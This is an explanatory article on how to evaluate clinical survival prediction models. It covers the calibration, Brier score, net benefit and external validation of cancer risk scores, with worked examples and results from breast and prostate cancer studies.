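Parker and colleagues decided to compare the top quarter with the rest only after an "ad-hoc inspection" of the results, so the gaps may be slightly too wide. The hazard ratio for the score, 1.40 per standard deviation (interval 1.30 to 1.51), avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on a cut-off.

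### Patients who change groups

A patient's risk label is unreliable if it depends on which scanner was used. In *Identifying Patients With Low Relapse Rate*, Bidard, Gessain and colleagues (2025) tested this for a model meant to identify low-risk patients among people with a high-risk form of early breast cancer. The model uses one microscope slide and four routine measurements, such as tumour size. The researchers scanned slides from 50 patients on three scanners, and no patient changed groups. They also compared slides from two blocks of the same tumour, prepared in different laboratories. The label was the same for 123 of 127 patients, or 97%.

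Percentages like this 97% overstate agreement when one group is small. If two unrelated labels each put a fifth of patients in the low-risk group, they will agree 68% of the time by chance. About 25 of the 127 patients would then be low-risk, so four changes could affect as many as one in six of them, which is still a good result.

A patient's risk group can also depend on which patients were in the training data. In *Robust estimation of the expected survival probabilities from high-dimensional Cox models*, Ternès, Rotolo and Michiels (2017) drew 200 bootstrap samples of the training patients, refitted the model to each, and recorded how much a patient's predicted survival varied. In a breast cancer trial with 1,574 patients and 462 genes, the intervals for individual patients' predicted survival were very wide. If a patient's interval includes the cut-off, a slightly different training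 set could have put that patient in the other group.

### Right order, wrong risks

Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. A badly calibrated model can still rank every group correctly by risk.

| Group | Patients | Predicted risk of death | Deaths | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 | 10% | 5 | 5% |
| Middle | 100 | 30% | 15 | 15% |
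| High | 100 | 60% | 30 | 30% |

If the doctors record the deaths at a single visit after five years, the log-rank p-value is about 0.00001. The Kaplan-Meier curves are well separated and in the right order. But every predicted risk is twice the observed one, so a high-risk patient would be told that the risk of dying within five years is 60% when it is really 30%. This could easily happen if the model was trained on data from patients treated before a better drug became available.

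The simplest check is to compare total predicted and observed deaths. The model predicts 10 + 30 + 60 = 100 deaths, but only 50 occurred, an observed-to-predicted ratio of 0.5. Researchers should also compare the groups one by one, because errors in opposite directions can cancel in the total.

Royston and Altman consider poor discrimination (failure to separate patients by risk) more serious than poor calibration, because researchers can correct the predicted risks but cannot make a useless score informative. In this example, halving every prediction would fix the calibration. The argument is fair as long as someone checks the calibration before doctors use the predictions.

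Lillelund and colleagues also describe two formal tests of calibration. 1-Calibration compares predicted and observed risks at one chosen time, while D-Calibration covers the whole predicted survival curve. If the predictions are right and follow-up is complete, a tenth of patients should die while their own predicted survival is between 100% and 90%, another tenth while it is between 90% and 80%, and so on. Both tests produce a p-value that, like the log-rank p-value, depends on sample size, so a badly calibrated model can pass in a small study and a well calibrated one can fail in a huge registry because of a trivial error.

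### Predicted curves over observed ones

A plot can show both the size of the errors and when they occur. Royston and Altman give the steps for a Cox model. Researchers need its baseline survival curve, $S_0(t)$, which is the predicted survival of a patient with a score of zero. For a patient with score $r_i$, the predicted curve is

$$\hat S_i(t) = S_0(t)^{\exp(r_i)}$$

They calculate this curve for every patient in the new dataset, average the curves within each risk group, and draw each group's average over its Kaplan-Meier curve.

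Averaging patients' predicted survival curves gives a different result from drawing the curve for their average score. If two patients have predicted five-year survival of 90% and 30%, the average is 60%, but a patient with a score halfway between theirs has a predicted survival of 70%. A plot based on average scores could therefore make a well-calibrated model look poorly calibrated.

Royston and Altman built a model from 1,546 breast cancer patients in Rotterdam and tested it on 686 patients from a German trial, 299 of whom relapsed or died. They divided patients into four risk groups using cut-offs from the Dutch data. The hazard ratio between the highest and lowest groups was 4.75 in the Dutch data and 6.33 in the German data, and the C-index fell only from 0.673 to 0.658. The ordering of the groups carried over better than the level of risk in each group, as the Kaplan-Meier curves for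 the same group did not fully agree between the two datasets in the first two years.

They also calculated the calibration slope, which is the coefficient of the score in a Cox model fitted to the new patients with the score as its only variable. The slope is 1 in the original data, and a lower value in new patients means that the predictions are too extreme. It was 0.97 in the German data. But the slope can be close to 1 even when all the predicted risks are too high or too low. In the example with doubled risks, it would be about 0.9, which most researchers would find acceptable.

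Repeating these checks on a published model requires its baseline survival curve, but Royston and Altman knew of no paper that had published one. They also cite a survey in which 9 of 38 studies with a multivariable model did not report its coefficients, so other researchers could not calculate the score.

### The Brier score and discrimination over time

The Brier score, which De Bin and colleagues used for the leukaemia gene scores, is sensitive to both calibration and discrimination, and lower scores are better. In the example with three groups, the model's doubled risks score 0.167. Giving all 300 patients the overall death rate of 16.7% as their risk would score 0.139, so the model's predictions are worse than this baseline despite its p-value of 0.00001. Halving the model's risks improves its score to 0.128.

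With censored data, researchers add the inverse-probability-of-censoring weights described earlier. If $\hat G(t)$ is the estimated chance of still being under observation at time t, from a reversed Kaplan-Meier curve, the score is

$$\mathrm{BS}(t)=\frac1n\left[\sum_{\text{events by }t}\frac{\hat S_i(t)^2}{\hat G(t_i)}+\sum_{\text{event-free at }t}\frac{(1-\hat S_i(t))^2}{\hat G(t)}\right]$$

Patients censored before t appear in neither sum, but they count in n and in the estimate of G.

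In the censoring example with 100 patients, 20 died in the first six months, 40 left at six months, and 10 of the other 40 died later in the year. Suppose a model correctly predicts one-year survival of 60% for everyone. The early deaths count once and contribute 20 × 0.36 = 7.2. As before, everyone still under observation after six months counts twice, so the 10 later deaths contribute 10 × 2 × 0.36 = 7.2 and the 30 survivors contribute 30 × 2 × 0.16 = 9.6. The total is 24, which gives a Brier score of 0.24, the same as complete follow-up would give. Dropping the censored patients would give 0.26 and make the correct prediction look slightly worse than it is.

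The same weights can be used to estimate the time-dependent AUC. At five years, this is the chance that a patient who died within five years had a higher score than a patient who was still alive. It is 0.70 for the three groups, counting ties as half, and doubling or halving the risks does not change it. Calculating it at several times shows whether a score predicts death throughout follow-up or mainly identifies patients who will die soon.

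### Net benefit at a decision threshold

None of these measures shows whether using the model would lead to better decisions. Net benefit does this by counting the treatments that the model would recommend. It requires a threshold, $p_t$, the risk above which doctors would treat. A threshold of 20% implies that treating one patient who would otherwise have the event is worth four unnecessary treatments, because the odds at 20% are 1 to 4. If the model recommends treatment for m of n patients, and their estimated risk and survival at the chosen time are $\hat F$ and $\hat S$, then

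$$\text{net benefit}=\frac{m}{n}\left(\hat F-\hat S\,\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}\right)$$

Both estimates can come from a Kaplan-Meier curve for the patients recommended for treatment, so the formula works with censored data.

At a threshold of 20%, the middle and high groups would be treated if the doubled risks were used. These groups contain 45 patients who would die and 155 who would not, so the net benefit is (45 − 155/4)/300, or 0.021. With the correct risks, only the high group's risk exceeds the threshold, and the net benefit doubles to 0.042. Treating everyone gives −0.042, and treating no one gives zero.

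At a threshold of 40%, doctors using the doubled risks would still treat the high group, and the net benefit is −0.056, so they would do better to ignore the model. The groups and their survival curves are the same in all these calculations, so the harm comes entirely from poor calibration.

Doctors and patients disagree about thresholds, so researchers usually plot net benefit over a range of them, a method called decision curve analysis. The range should come from the decision at hand, because picking the threshold where the model looks best is another way of choosing a favourable cut-off. Net benefit also assumes that the treatment's relative effect is about the same in all patients, which researchers can check only with treatment data.

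### What survival papers measure

Lillelund and colleagues reviewed 92 papers on survival prediction from 2023 to 2025 and concluded that about 72% used measures that did not match their aims. Harrell's C-index appeared in 62 papers, and at most 12 gave a numerical measure of calibration. In a typical mismatch, researchers aim to predict survival probabilities but report only the C-index.

The 72% is best read as the share of papers with at least one of two problems: they used unsuitable measures, or they did not state, justify or correct for their assumptions about censoring. It therefore includes some papers whose measures did suit their aims. The sample was also deliberately chosen to favour machine-learning research.

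Lillelund and colleagues also tested how censoring affects both models and measures. They simulated survival times, applied different kinds of censoring, and fitted a Cox model each time. Because the data were simulated, they knew when each censored patient would have had the event and could calculate the model's true performance. The table gives averages over 100 repetitions. The integrated Brier score is the Brier score averaged over follow-up, and τ is the strength of the dependence between censoring time and event time.

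| Censoring | True C-index | True integrated Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.634 | 0.090 |
| Independent, given the patient's features | 0.634 | 0.084 |
| Dependent, τ = 0.25 | 0.628 | 0.132 |
| Dependent, τ = 0.50 | 0.618 | 0.199 |
| Dependent, τ = 0.75 | 0.609 | 0.245 |

Dependent censoring hardly affected the ranking of patients, but it nearly tripled the error in their predicted survival. The usual estimates of the C-index and Brier score, calculated without the hidden event times, also became less accurate. The estimated scores could improve while true performance got worse.

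Krstajic's simulation has a similar problem, apparently by accident. In a second version, he censored 30% of the patients at a random time before their death. Patients who would die early were therefore censored early, which made the censoring dependent. Estimated five-year survival rose from 20.5% to 24.6% in the high-risk group and from 35.75% to 42.4% in the low-risk group. The groups were still clearly separated, but both curves were too high.

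Lillelund and colleagues respond to two objections to their position. The first is that the C-index is a sensible general measure for papers about new methods, because it does not require calibrated probabilities and tends to improve along with other measures. They reply that models trained only to rank patients, such as the neural network DeepSurv, were poorly calibrated when researchers reproduced them. The second is that any bias from censoring affects all models on the same dataset, so comparisons remain fair. They reply that the bias can differ between models, for example when only one allows for dependent censoring.

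The second objection seems reasonable when the only question is which of two similar models ranks patients better. It doesn't help a patient who wants to know their risk, because the bias remains even when both models share it.

Royston and Altman's support for Kaplan-Meier curves is compatible with this position. The curves show the observed risk in each group over time, which a C-index does not. Adding the predicted curves to the same figure also lets readers check calibration.

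### Validation with everything fixed beforehand

All these measures are most convincing in external validation, which tests a finished model on patients from another place, time or study. Royston and Altman's guiding principle is to apply the model exactly as in the original data, without refitting any coefficients. For a machine-learning model, this includes image processing, rescaling of measurements, handling of missing values and the cut-off. Rescaling a gene's measurements by their average in the new cohort, for instance, would make each patient's score depend on who else was in the study.

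Bidard and colleagues followed this principle closely. They trained their model on 6,164 breast cancer patients and chose the cut-off that made the low-risk group as large as possible while keeping its rate of distant recurrence below 5% at eight years. They locked every component of the model on 12 November 2024, then applied it, one patient at a time, to stored slides from 402 patients in the French CANTO study and 231 in the control arm of the UNIRAD trial. Nobody could see the outcomes until every patient had a label.

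The event was distant recurrence or death from breast cancer.

| | Low-risk | Not low-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 123 | 510 |
| Events | 5 | 88 |
| Risk at five years | 1.8% | 11.0% |
| Risk at nine years | 4.6% (2.0 to 10.1) | 23.0% (19.6 to 27.0) |

The hazard ratio, accounting for competing deaths, was 0.21 (interval 0.09 to 0.52). Cross-validation in the original patients had given 0.26, so the separation did not shrink. This is unusually good evidence, especially because 98% of the new patients had chemotherapy after surgery, compared with about 9% of the original patients. The groups' nine-year risks differed by 18 percentage points (rough interval 12 to 23).

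The evidence is weaker for the conclusion that low-risk patients "may safely forgo" newer drugs. Their estimated nine-year risk is based on five events, with only 35 patients still under observation at nine years, and the true risk could be as high as 10%. A doctor who would offer a drug only above 12% risk could rely on the low-risk label, but one with a 5% threshold could not tell from these data whether to offer it. None of the patients took the newer drugs, so the study also could not measure how much benefit low-risk patients would miss.

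Another validation of Artera's prostate model used groups fixed in advance. UroToday's *ASCO GU 2026* (2026) describes its results in 1,797 men with localised cancer from the CHHiP radiotherapy trial, followed for a median of 14.3 years. Compared with the low-risk group, the hazard ratio for recurrence was 1.90 in the intermediate group and 5.07 in the high-risk group (interval 3.77 to 6.81). These are strong results, but a hazard ratio of 5 could mean risks of 2% and 10%, or of 15% and 56%, and doctors would treat those two situations very differently.

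Two validations of the same groups can also give different risks. *Validation of minimal risk of recurrence classification by the Breast Cancer Index* reports the risk of distant recurrence in four groups of patients with early breast cancer.

| Patients | Minimal | Low | Intermediate | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch cancer registry (1,264) | 4.8% | 3.3% | 8.0% | 12.4% |
| TEAM trial (978) | 3.8% | 8.3% | 12.6% | 22.7% |

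The p-value was below 0.001 in both cohorts. The minimal group's risk was also below 5% in both, as the developers had promised. But in the registry the low group did better than the minimal group, perhaps by chance, since the minimal group had only about nine recurrences. The high group's risk in the registry was about the same as the intermediate group's risk in the trial. A doctor could reasonably use the minimal label, but would need local data before telling a high-risk patient what the high label means.

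### Reporting guidelines

Guidelines recommend reporting much of this information. REMARK, which covers studies of tumour markers, recommends that researchers explain how they chose any cut-off and include Kaplan-Meier plots for survival outcomes. TRIPOD+AI, the 2024 guideline for prediction models, recommends that they explain any classification and how they found its thresholds, and specify how they measured performance, such as discrimination, calibration and clinical utility. Reviewers can use PROBAST+AI, a companion tool from 2025, to judge whether the choice of patients, predictors, outcome or analysis could have biased a study. Even a fully reported study can be biased. If researchers disclose that they chose the cut-off using the test patients' survival, they have met the reporting requirement, but their p-value is still wrong.
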